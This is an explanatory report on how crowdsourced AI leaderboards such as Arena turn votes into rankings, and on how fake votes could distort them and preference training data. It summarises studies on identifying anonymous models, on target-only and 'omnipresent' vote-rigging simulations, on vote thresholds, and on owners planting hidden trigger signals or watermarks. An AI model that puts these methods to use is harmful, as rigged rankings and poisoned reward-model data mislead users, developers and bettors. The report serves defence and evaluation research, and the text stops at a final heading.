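# Defending crowdsourced AI leaderboards and preference votes against fake participation

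## How does a vote become a ranking, and who gains from faking one?

A crowdsourced AI leaderboard ranks models by the votes of people who try them. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models and picks the better one, and a statistical method turns millions of these choices into a ranking. The largest such site is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which was later renamed LMArena. The Next Web (2026) dates its incorporation as a company to April 2025. AI developers also use choices of this form to train their models. Both uses depend on the votes coming from separate people who report what they actually prefer. Software, hired voters and companies with a stake in the result can all undermine that condition. Online advertising has faced a similar problem for about twenty years, because a click on an advertisement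 is also anonymous, cheap to produce and worth money to somebody.

In *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founders (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argued that ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, have two weaknesses: the questions leak into training data over time, and much of what people want from a chatbot has no single correct answer. A free site open to anyone collects new questions from real use. By January 2024, some 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average, and the founders found that those votes agreed well with expert raters. A few votes from each of many unconnected people is close to what a pollster would want, but it is difficult to maintain that pattern once someone has a stake in the result.

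### From prompt to vote

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The user types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user picks one, declares a tie, marks both as bad, or continues the conversation until one model seems better. The site reveals the names after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site then draws a new pair for the next vote, even if the user stays in the same chat.

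Users cannot choose which models they judge. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every battle includes at least one publicly available model. Public models normally have equal chances of appearing, except that new and leading ones appear more often. If a hundred models had equal chances, each would appear in one battle out of fifty on average. Somebody who wanted to vote only on one model would have to submit prompts in about forty-nine other battles for each vote, which is why studies of attacks count interactions (every prompt submitted, whether or not a vote follows) separately from votes.

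Arena guards against partisan voting mainly by hiding the models' names, and it counts only votes cast before the names appear. Votes from a separate mode, in which users choose the two models themselves, don't count toward the leaderboard. Chiang and colleagues also described a keyword filter that discards conversations mentioning a model or its maker, since a user could otherwise ask the model who it is. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, examines what a false voter would have to do under these rules: work out which model wrote an answer, vote for or against that model whatever the answer's quality, and skip battles without that model.

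Arena invites visitors to submit as many prompts and votes as they like, subject to rate limits and bot checks. The ranking is based on total votes, so one busy visitor can outweigh a hundred casual ones.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for experiments that compare things in pairs. Each AI model gets one number, its strength. The gap between two numbers gives the chance that one model beats the other:

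P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two scores. The 400 and the 10 come from chess ratings and only set the size of a point. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the formula's result, so a score of 1,500 means nothing by itself.

Very small shifts in voting separate ranks that look quite different in a headline. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its text leaderboard with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fifth with 1,507. Leaving ties aside, a 20-point gap means that Gemini should win 1/(1 + 10^(−20/400)), or about 52.9%, of battles between the two. If 29 in every thousand of those votes switched from Gemini to Claude, the models would be level. Gemini should win 51.0% of its battles against the second-placed model, which trails by 7 points, and about 55% against the fifteenth-placed model,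 which trails by 34.

A computer calculates all the models' scores together by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. In the plain version of the method, each model's predicted total of wins across all its opponents then equals its actual total. That prediction depends on the opponents' scores, which in turn depend on their own battles with other models.

Votes between two models can also change the score of a third. Suppose models A and B have split 100 battles evenly, B and C have split another 100 evenly, and A has never met C. All three have the same score. If ten votes switch from C to B, B leads C 60 to 40, and the fit places B 70 points above C. A is still level with B, so A also rises to 70 points above C, although no vote involving A has changed. On a real leaderboard, A and C would also meet, and their battles would reduce this effect but not remove it.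 An attacker can exploit the effect, and a defender who inspects only a suspicious model's battles will miss part of the damage.

Some votes also count more than others. The site does not draw all pairs equally often, so Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the chance of drawing that pair, to keep frequently drawn pairs from dominating the result. This correction is sound for honest votes, but it also gives extra weight to a false vote on a rarely drawn pair.

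Arena adds further terms to the formula to correct for distortions it knows about. One set, called style control, adjusts for features such as an answer's length and formatting, so that scores compare answers of similar style. In March 2026 the company began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started to count those votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two biases in them: users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores, which it can do because it knows which answer was on the left and who made each model. Its data doesn't show which voters were paid, so it can't correct for paid votes in the same way.

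Every score has a margin of error, which affects what a false vote can achieve. Arena lists a new model once its rating has settled, after at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes, the margin is a little over plus or minus 21 points, even if the opponents are evenly matched and their own scores are well established. That is wider than the current gap between first and fifth place. In the worked example for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, the models in fourth to seventh place are within 5 points of each other and their intervals all overlap. The founders' original ranking rule accounted for this uncertainty by placing one model below another only if their intervals did not overlap.

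These intervals measure only sampling error. They are calculated as if every vote were honest, so many fake votes narrow the interval around a wrong score. A reader who takes a narrow interval as a sign of reliability would have the most confidence in the score of the model with the most votes, even if many of those votes were fake.

Refitting does help defenders in one way, by letting them correct mistakes. In July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The operator can likewise drop suspect votes and refit the scores without them.

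### The same vote as training data

Each record in preference data holds a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which answer a person preferred. Developers use these records to train a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts the program until the preferred answers tend to score higher. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry curve, which converts the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that a person would prefer the first. The developer then trains a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. From then on, no person needs to look at each answer, and errors in the original votes can affect the chatbot's answers to prompts that no voter saw. Unlike a leaderboard, which stores one number per model, a reward model can score any text, so votes that always favour one company's model can train it to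 give higher scores to that company's way of writing.

The two kinds of collection differ in how well anyone knows the contributors. Chiang and colleagues compared their Chatbot Arena data, which had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, with a well-known set from the AI company Anthropic, which had 338,704 from 143 people. A company can vet 143 people but can do very little to vet 90,000 strangers, though it gets a much wider range of questions from them. Arena's *How It Works* tells users that the company shares some of their feedback with model developers, and by January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, had publicly released records of about 145,000 battles. A false vote meant for the leaderboard can therefore end up in a training set, even if the voter didn't plan it.

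### Who casts false votes

A false vote is one cast to move a ranking rather than to report which answer the voter preferred. Synthetic participation means votes or ratings that pass for independent human opinion but come from software, paid people or one person with many accounts. An employee who recognises the firm's own model and votes for it from a personal account casts a false vote that isn't synthetic, so checking that visitors are human wouldn't stop it. A paid rater who secretly has a chatbot do the work to finish early produces synthetic participation without wanting to move a ranking.

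The cheapest false participant is a script, a program that submits prompts and votes by fixed rules. Scripts are fast, but defenders can look for their repetitive behavior. An AI agent, meaning a language model that operates a browser on its own, costs more per vote but can write a new question each time, pause for a believable interval and vote sensibly in battles its operator does not care about. Hired people can pass puzzles designed to stop machines, but they must be paid and told which way to vote, so the scheme becomes known to people with little reason to keep it secret.

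Sybil accounts are accounts that appear to belong to different people but are controlled by one person or group. The term applies whether a script, an AI agent or hired workers operate the accounts. Most voting limits apply to each account or network address, so a cheater without Sybil accounts soon reaches the limit.

Staff and fans are a difficult case because they are real people, often with one account each. An engineer who spent a year shaping a model's tone may honestly like that tone best, and a vote cast for that reason is genuine. If the same engineer recognises the model and votes for it without reading the other answer, the vote is false, but the two votes look identical in the log. No technical measure can determine a voter's motive from one click. A site can only hope to notice a pattern across many votes, or a group of voters who agree with each other more than strangers do.

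### What a place on the list is worth

Arena has built a large business on these votes. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the platform had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and had over 10 million visitors a month. Those totals include its rankings of models for images, video and programming; the text leaderboard was based on 9.2 million votes in November. Annualised revenue, which projects the recent pace of sales over a full year, had passed $100 million, up from $30 million in January. Roof and Drew reported the company's January valuation in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, and by October it was valued at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

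Arena earns its money partly from the companies it ranks. It says it supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, model laboratories and developers. Developers can also test unreleased models there under code names before choosing which to publish. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, AI laboratories also pay for private evaluations and preference data at Design Arena, a smaller site where the public votes for free. Design Arena had about ten employees and some 5.3 million users in August 2026.

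This arrangement gives the operator a strong reason to keep fake votes out, since customers would pay little for a ranking they believed to be rigged. It also gives the operator a weaker reason to ignore bots, whose votes and visits add to the totals that help a young company raise money. Advertising networks that earned money on the clicks they were supposed to screen were in much the same position.

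Developers gain attention from a high ranking. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, the ranking influences funding decisions, product launches and publicity, among other things. A company can gain by raising its own model or lowering a rival's, and its investors, employees and admirers share some of that interest. In 2025, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found in simulation that roughly a thousand votes could change a ranking. A motive doesn't show that an attack has happened, though, and Arena stated that year that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its live leaderboard.

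Prediction markets give people with no connection to any developer a reason to fake votes. Polymarket and Kalshi, two exchanges where traders buy contracts on future events, have both listed contracts on which company's model would top Arena's text leaderboard on a given date. These contracts pay according to rank, so a one-point lead pays as much as a fifty-point lead. In late November, the best non-Google model was 15 points behind the leader, a gap that corresponds to winning 47.8% of battles against it. The false ranking also has to last only until the contract settles. If Arena deletes the fake votes and corrects the ranking a week later, the exchange may already have paid out.

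## Does hiding the models' names stop partisan voting?

Someone who wants to push a particular model up the ranking has to know which of the two answers it wrote. Otherwise, their votes help the model's opponents as often as the model. Hiding the names is therefore the first defence, and it should keep ordinary brand loyalty out of most votes without inconveniencing honest visitors. In tests, though, it has worked poorly against anyone who prepares in advance.

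### Asking a model who it is

The simplest way for a voter to get round anonymity is to ask the model what it is. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested five such questions on 22 models. "Who are you?" revealed the family or maker more than 90% of the time for each of the seven models in the paper's main results. The fuller results in the appendix vary much more. The same question worked 16% of the time on one version of GPT-4o and never on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another wording worked 99.9% of the time on that version of GPT-4o, but none of the five worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The answers also tended to give only a family name, such as Llama, while a leaderboard ranks each version separately.

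Arena's keyword filter discards conversations in which a model reveals its name, so voters gain little by asking for it. Researchers have pointed out that a model can also give its name in an encoded form, which a plain text search would miss. Developers can prevent this by building models that don't reveal their identity. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) reports that users made about 300 attempts to get anonymous models on developer platforms to identify themselves and received no credible answers.

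However, voters can identify a model even when its replies don't name it. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to identify exact models from one-word replies to requests such as "Name a color". Most models reply with the same few words, but a model that answers "petrichor" where the others answer "lavender" tends to do so again. Of 96 online services tested this way, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. A name filter would not block these words. But the method needs a series of replies from the same model, and a run of requests for one-word replies followed by a vote would look odd in a site's records.

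### Recognising a model by its style

The style of ordinary answers is enough to identify many models. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, researchers collected 50 answers from each model to every prompt, using 200 prompts in each of eight categories. For each pairing of a prompt and a target model, they trained a classifier to tell the target's answers from other models' answers. Half the answers came from the target, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. Classifiers that used only the length of an answer were 63% to 78% accurate on English prompts, and those that used only word counts were 92% to 96% accurate. Models were easier to tell apart on prompts involving mathematics, programming or requests for harmful material, and on some prompts in other languages. Accuracy exceeded 95% on the most suitable prompts.

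Each of those classifiers was trained on answers to a single prompt, so a site could make them less effective by discarding repeated prompts. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could also recognize models from their answers to new prompts. They trained a small language model on answers from 25 models to 4,000 prompts, then tested it on answers to prompts it hadn't seen. Its first guess was right about 79% of the time, and its first five guesses included the right model 97% of the time, compared with 4% and 20% for random guessing. Halving the training data lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

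Min and colleagues also tested the classifier on answers from Arena itself, using the mode in which users choose both models. For each of two sets of new prompts, they collected 30 answers from each of three models. The classifier got 161 of the 180 right. Its worst result was 22 out of 30, for Gemma 2 9B on one of the sets. Three models is a small sample, but the result suggests that classifiers can also work on answers collected outside a laboratory.

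Newer models have not been much harder to recognise. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) tried to identify answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in a pool of 12 models. For each target, they trained another model to imitate it, varied the strength of the imitation, and used the resulting text to teach a detector finer differences. Given two answers to an Arena prompt, one of them always from the target, the detector picked the target's answer 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude and 100% for Gemini. A detector using word counts was right 71%, 85% and 89% of the time, respectively.

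Hiding the prompt from the detector lowered its score for GPT-4o only from 91% to 88% and hardly affected the other two, so the detector relies mostly on the writing, not on how well an answer fits the question. It also stayed effective when Cho and Kim replaced the pool with models whose Arena scores were close together, which means it wasn't simply telling strong models from weak ones.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, had less success with commercial models. They tested ten models from 2024. For each one, they drew 200 answers from public Arena data, a quarter of them written by that model, and tried to pick out that model's answers. They then measured what share of their picks were right. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. For these, the researchers calculated how likely each candidate model was to produce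 the text, word by word. More than 80% of the picks were right for six of the seven, and slightly fewer for Qwen2 72B. For many models, the first 30 or so word fragments of an answer were enough.

The other three were GPT models that outsiders can use only through OpenAI's interface, where those probabilities were not available. For these, Fleisig and colleagues generated one answer of their own per prompt and compared it with the Arena answer character by character. Only 40% to 50% of these attributions were right, against 25% by chance. Character comparison is a crude method, so this result does not show that keeping a model's files private protects its anonymity. In the easier test with known prompts, word counts had already been enough to identify GPT-4o mini, one of the three, with 96% accuracy.

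By late 2026, a would-be false voter may not need to train anything to recognise a company's models. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to identify the authors of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 AI companies. The five models were given no examples and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Their explanations cited GPT's hedging, Gemini's piled-up adjectives and Claude's spaces around dashes. These results may not hold on Arena, because chat answers are a different kind of text and often shorter.

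### Where recognition still fails

Identifying the company behind a text is easier than identifying the exact model. Fable 5.2, the best of the five models in that test, named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. For the eight companies outside the big three, it identified the right company only 35% of the time. The three strongest models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output.

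How much hiding the models' names protects a leaderboard depends on what the false voter wants. Someone who has bet on a company could succeed just by recognising which models are that company's, although their votes would be spread over all of those models, most of them far from first place. A developer's rival who wants to lower the ranking of one new release would have more trouble, because they would need to recognise that particular model.

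Trained classifiers can distinguish closely related models better, but they lose accuracy when the models are updated. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on the oldest of four versions in each of five model families. When the version, subject and writing instructions all matched the training data, the best five methods identified the family more than 99% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 70–84% on later versions, and to 63–74% when the subject and writing instructions changed as well.

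That protection probably doesn't last long after a release, because anyone who can query the new model can collect fresh samples and retrain. Models that developers test on Arena under code names are safer from outsiders, who have no samples they know came from those models.

The tests also involved only 10 to 34 models, far fewer than the number on the live site, which Fleisig and colleagues put at about 300. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test set for recognising AI-written computer code, argues that identifying individual models becomes impractical as their number grows and that identifying model families scales better. But an attacker targeting one model only has to tell it apart from the rest, and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that accuracy on that task fell only slightly when the other answers came from a larger pool.

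A more serious limit is that the target appears rarely. In most of these tests it was common, producing half of all answers in one, a quarter in another, and one of every pair in a third. Suppose that 100 models appear equally often, and that a detector misclassifies 5% of the target's answers and 5% of other models' answers. A thousand battles produce 2,000 answers, of which 20 come from the target. The detector flags 19 of those as the target's, along with 99 of the other 1,980. About five out of six flagged answers therefore come from other models, even though the detector is 95% accurate. An attacker can reduce these false matches by setting a stricter threshold, but will then miss more of the target's answers. Both kinds of error waste effort and weaken an attack, but they don't prevent it.

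### The owner's advantage

A model's owner can look up whether the model wrote an answer, instead of inferring it from the writing as an outsider must. When a battle includes a commercial model, the answer normally comes through its developer's own service. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that the developer could log everything the service produces and check each Arena answer against the log. This works for any style or prompt, even with a newly released model. It also largely avoids false alarms, since two models seldom write the same long answer word for word.

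A developer has other ways to recognize its own model. It knows what the model was trained on and can find prompts that the model answers in an unusual way, or it can train the model to give a hidden signal when a certain phrase appears. It can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but anyone with the key can test for. Outsiders rarely know how a company's watermark works, and many models have none, so watermarks help the owner far more than anyone else.

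Fans and bettors without inside access can't use these methods. The methods identify only the owner's models, which is enough for target-only voting, where the attacker casts false votes only in battles that include the target. All-battle voting also uses battles between other models, so the attacker must recognise competitors too, and a developer has little advantage over an outsider in doing that.

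### Could a site disguise the answers?

Giving every answer the same formatting would not be enough to hide which model wrote it. Min and colleagues stripped headings, bold type and list markers from the answers before training their classifier, and it still reached 79%. They also dropped very short answers, which had helped little in training. Limiting answers to a sentence or two might therefore hide the models better, but the votes would then provide much less information about them.

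Another model could reword every answer before the voter sees it, but none of these studies tested that on a text leaderboard. The closest evidence concerns text written by people. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting such text with AI only partly hid the author, because the content still gave clues. Rewording would still prevent an owner from finding an exact match in its logs.

Leaderboards for image generators have the same weakness. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 280 prompts from a public leaderboard and had each of 22 generators make 30 images per prompt. They converted each image into numbers, averaged these into a profile for each generator, and matched an unknown image to the nearest profile. The first guess was right 91% of the time, against less than 5% by chance. The attacker did not need to choose the prompt.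 Naseh and colleagues urge operators to adopt stronger anonymisation.

Thoroughly disguising text answers would probably make the votes less useful, because the features that identify a model are often the ones people vote on. Arena has to correct its scores for length and formatting because both sway voters. If one rewriter reworded every answer, people would compare two passages in the same style. They might still favour the more accurate answer, but their votes would no longer show which chatbot people prefer to use, and the rewriter could add mistakes. To get realistic votes, a site has to show the answers more or less as the models wrote them, so its other defences have to work even when voters can recognise the models.

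## How many false votes does it take to move a model?

The number of false votes needed depends mostly on how far ahead the other model is and how many honest votes support its lead. Suppose only two models compete and they are 20 points apart, as first and fifth place were on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Over 10,000 honest battles, the stronger model should win about 52.9%, or 5,288 to 4,712. Its lead is 576 wins, so 577 false votes for the weaker model would put the weaker model ahead. If the gap were 7 points, as it was between first and second place, about 200 false votes would be enough.

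In general, if the stronger model wins a share p of n honest battles, an attacker needs to add n × (2p − 1) votes to cancel its lead. Doubling the honest votes doubles that number, and doubling a small gap in points very nearly doubles it. Visitors can only add votes. Someone who could change recorded votes would need only half as many, 288 instead of 576, because each change takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

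On a real leaderboard, the target is also compared with many other models, and the site calculates all the scores together, so this simple sum no longer gives the number of false votes needed. Researchers have estimated it by adding simulated false votes to real voting records from Arena and recalculating the ranking. None of them tried to change a model's rank on the live site.

### Voting only when the target appears

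The simplest attack is target-only voting, in which the attacker votes only in battles that include the target model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* simulated it on 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 people, covering 129 models. The simulated attacker recognised the target with 95% accuracy, and the researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions. The second column below gives the number of existing votes from battles that included the target.

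| Change in rank | Target's existing votes | False votes needed | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| First to second | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| Third to fourth | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 2,443 | 1,304 | 85,000 |

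The 696 votes that moved the second-placed model into first equalled 3.5% of the votes that model had received and 0.04% of all votes on the leaderboard. The first percentage is more useful because a model's score depends mainly on its own battles. A leaderboard with many votes can therefore look safer than it is.

The number of votes needed also depends on the gaps between neighbouring models. The fifth-placed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, needed 322 votes to reach fourth place but 2,367 to reach third. Pushing GPT-4o mini down from fourth to fifth took 163 votes, while pushing GPT-4o down from third to fourth took 3,125. Six of the eight one-place moves the researchers tested within the top five took fewer than 1,000 votes. The other two took 1,236 and 3,125, although the researchers wrote that a one-place move needs fewer than 1,000.

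Low-ranked models were easier to move because they had fewer votes. The last-placed model, Llama 13B, climbed 50 places on fewer than half the votes that Claude needed to get from fifth to first. But few people would pay to move a model from 129th place to 79th, so the results for the top of the list are a better guide to the risk.

The interactions are a much bigger obstacle than the votes. If all 129 models are equally likely to appear, a given model takes part in about one battle in 65, and the totals in the table mostly follow that ratio. Even the route to first place that needed the fewest prompts took 45,000, on a site where the average person in the records had cast three or four votes. A site that counts only votes would miss nearly all of this activity.

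The vote totals also seem too low. If the attacker wrongly identifies the target in 5% of the battles where it doesn't appear, 206,000 interactions should produce about 10,000 mistaken votes. The reported figure of 3,127 is close to the number of battles in which the target would really have appeared, so it probably excludes mistaken votes. Those votes would hardly affect the ranking, since they would be scattered across all the other models, but they would raise the number of false votes in the record to about four times what the table suggests.

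Recognizing the target model more accurately saved the simulated attacker few votes. Raising Llama 13B by 50 places took 1,246 votes with perfect recognition and 1,383 with 90% accuracy, though the number of interactions rose from 80,000 to 100,000. The attacker's choices in battles without the target also made little difference. Moving from fifth to first took 206,000 interactions, and voting at random or declaring a tie in those battles reduced that to between 192,000 and 196,000.

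### Voting in every battle

Target-only voting wastes about 64 of every 65 battles. Min and colleagues proposed all-battle voting instead, which they call "omnipresent rigging". It works because votes between two models can change the score of a third, as in the earlier example of models A, B and C.

With enough votes, an attacker can move the target past a rival just ahead of it without voting in any of the target's battles. When the rival meets a weak model, the attacker votes for the weak model, which lowers the rival's score. The weak model's score rises, so the target's past wins against it count for more and the target's own score also goes up slightly. Min and colleagues give an informal proof that any new vote affects every model connected to it through past battles, but the proof doesn't show whether the effect is large or whether it helps the target. The attacker has to work that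 out for each battle.

In one version of the attack, the simulated attacker had the full voting record. For each battle, it calculated the effect of voting for either model, declaring a tie or abstaining, and chose the option that most improved the target's score relative to the model one place above. In a second version, the attacker had only the published scores and estimated the effects from those. The two versions did about equally well in most tests, so keeping the detailed voting record private would give a leaderboard little protection.

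Min and colleagues ran their simulations on about 1.7 million votes covering 129 models, and held back a tenth of the votes to stand in for other users. They first assumed the attacker knew every model's name. They tested six low-ranked models, which started in 92nd place on average. Over 20,000 battles, all-battle voting raised them about 10 places. Target-only voting raised them about 4 on average, or 5 if the attacker abstained whenever the target was absent. With 5,000 battles, the models rose 5 places under all-battle voting and at most 1 under target-only voting. With 50,000, they rose about 22 and 13 places.

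Both attackers in these comparisons take part in the same number of battles, but the all-battle attacker casts far more votes. The target should appear in about 310 of 20,000 battles. An attacker who abstained from the rest would gain 5 places with about 310 false votes, while the all-battle attacker would cast up to 20,000 to gain 10. All-battle voting gains more places per prompt, which helps an attacker if the site limits prompts, but it also leaves far more false votes for the site to find.

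The attack moved higher-ranked models much less, so the ten-place gain is not evidence of a threat to the top of the leaderboard. When Min and colleagues repeated the 20,000-battle test on 22 other models, many of them near the top, all-battle voting raised them by only about 2 places on average, and target-only voting by about 1. GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place with either method, and none of the 22 reached first.

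Further tests on low-ranked models, again with 20,000 battles, relaxed some of the favourable assumptions:

- **Unrecognised models.** When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles, the gain from all-battle voting fell from about 10 places to 4 with the full voting record and 6 with only the published scores. Target-only voting gained 2 places if the attacker abstained from the other battles, 3 if it voted in them as ordinary users would, and none if it declared ties or voted at random.
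- **A target that never appears.** All-battle voting still gained 5 or 6 places. Target-only voting gained none, and random votes or ties in the other battles cost the target 3 places.
- **Honest votes arriving at the same time.** Adding 100,000 of them reduced the gains by about one place on average.

The honest votes in the last result outnumbered the false ones five to one, but they only diluted the false votes. They mostly matched the scores that earlier honest votes had produced, and 100,000 votes is a small addition to a record of about 1.5 million. A site that discovers an attack has to find the false votes and remove them, because it can't rely on new votes to repair the ranking quickly.

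Fleisig and colleagues tested all-battle voting on a smaller board, with just over 100,000 votes and 55 models. They allowed up to 10,000 false votes, about 10% of the total, and again assumed that the attacker could identify the models. Command R rose the most, from 41st to 21st. Twenty-three models rose by more than ten places, and every model below second place could gain at least one. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes.

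A much simpler rule, which requires no recalculation, is to vote for the target if it is present and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. With this rule, the largest gain fell to 15 places, but 15 models reached the top five, compared with eight under the more elaborate method. The rule may have done well near the top because upsets pull the leaders down. An attacker who followed it would produce unusually many upsets.

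Some models were much easier to move than others. In a statistical analysis, the best predictor of this was the number of competitors up to 50 points above the target. A model just below a tight cluster can pass several others with a small rise in score, while a model below a wide gap may gain many points without passing any. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had taken part in more battles. The number of places gained is therefore a poor measure of how much an attack has distorted the scores.

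### Larger boards and newer models

The number of false votes needed to move a leaderboard grows only in proportion to its total votes. Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from 25% to 200% of its original size while keeping false votes at about 10% of the total, and the largest gain in rank stayed roughly the same. If that pattern holds, a leaderboard with fifty times as many votes would need about fifty times as many false ones.

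Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. The 2% that was enough to gain two or three places would be 100,000 votes there, and the 10% that produced the largest gains would be 500,000. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond what the researchers tested. Their largest dataset had about 200,000 votes, resampled from the original 100,000, so it had no new models or kinds of voter. Arena's coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to the original dataset, so the simulated results should apply to them more directly.

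The three sets of simulations agree fairly well when compared by battles, although they look inconsistent when compared by votes. The 45,000 interactions that took a model from second to first equalled 2.7% of the votes on that board. Fleisig and colleagues needed less than 2% for many gains of two or three places, and Min and colleagues raised higher-ranked models about two places with 1.2%. As a rough guide, an attacker has to take part in battles equal to 1–3% of the board's votes to move a well-established model by a place or two. On a board with 5 million votes, that is 50,000 to 150,000 battles.

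It takes far fewer false votes to move a new model. Suppose it has 2,000 votes and has won half of its battles against opponents of equal strength. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, 41 extra wins would raise it by 7 points, the gap between first and second place in November. With so few votes, its margin of error is about 15 points either way, so chance could move it just as far, and nobody could tell from the score alone whether chance or false votes were the cause.

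New models also appear more often, so an attacker wastes far fewer prompts on battles without the target model. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) describe running 100 automated prompts on the live site in October 2024, voting only for ties to avoid favouring any model. Two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model released two days later, each wrote 10% of the answers. Because each battle has two answers, each version appeared in about one battle in five. At that rate, 696 votes for one model would take about 3,500 battles instead of 45,000.

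One hundred prompts from one day is a small sample, and Arena may now choose its pairs differently. Still, the timing suits a dishonest developer, who knows when a new model will go on the site and can recognise its answers. False votes have the most effect in the first days after a release, when a model has few honest votes and gets the most attention. An operator could reduce the risk by waiting for more votes before ranking a new model, or by checking its early votes more strictly.

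### When a handful of votes decides first place

Some studies report much smaller numbers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting two of the 57,477 votes in a public Arena dataset changed which model came first. GPT-4-1106-preview replaced GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

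Both deleted votes were surprising losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, one to the model in 43rd place and the other to the model in 45th. Upsets like these have an unusually strong effect on Bradley-Terry scores because a vote pulls on a score in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, 19 times as much.

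Huang and colleagues found such votes by estimating how much each one affected the gap between two neighbouring models. They then deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. The recalculation confirms that the leader changes, but the search may miss a smaller set that would also change it.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to changes other than deletion. In the same set of 57,477 votes, deleting five, reversing three or adding nine was enough to change the leader. The deletion count is higher than the earlier study's, which shows how much these counts depend on the details of the method. In both studies, each count is the smallest the researchers found, and fewer votes might be enough.

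These results don't show that nine visitors could change the leader on Arena. The researchers chose the most influential edits from the complete record, where they could see every model's name and no other votes were changing. A visitor can't delete or reverse another person's vote, or choose which two models to compare. The nine added votes needed particular pairings, and on a board of 64 models a given pair would come up about once in 2,000 battles if all pairs were equally likely. The visitor would also have to recognise both models, while other people's votes kept changing the scores.

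The top two models in this dataset were also almost tied, so nearly any well-chosen change could reverse their order. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made up to 30 random changes, the overall ranking hardly moved. Adding votes, the only one of these changes that an outsider can make, did not always change the leader. Reversing 25 votes did so on a dataset for image tasks, and reversing 12 did so on one for web-development tasks, but the researchers found no set of added votes that changed the leader on either, even when they allowed additions equal to 5% of the dataset.

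Near-ties at the top are common in other rankings too. Huang and colleagues changed the leader of an image-task leaderboard by deleting 28 of 29,845 votes, and that of a search leaderboard by deleting 61 of 24,469. In a dataset of professional basketball results, which involves no voting, deleting 17 of 109,892 games was enough. The most stable of the AI datasets was MT-bench, in which expert judges compared answers to 80 prepared questions. Changing its leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the expert judges and carefully prepared questions may explain this. But MT-bench included only six models, whose scores are likely to be further apart than those of 64, so the comparison doesn't show how much expert judges would help a leaderboard with many models.

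These studies are more useful to operators than to attackers, because an operator has the complete record and can check before publishing whether the leader depends on a few votes. The check took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. It also shows that a filter used to clean the data can change the leader by itself if it wrongly removes a few honest votes that happened to be upsets.

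### Requiring a clear lead

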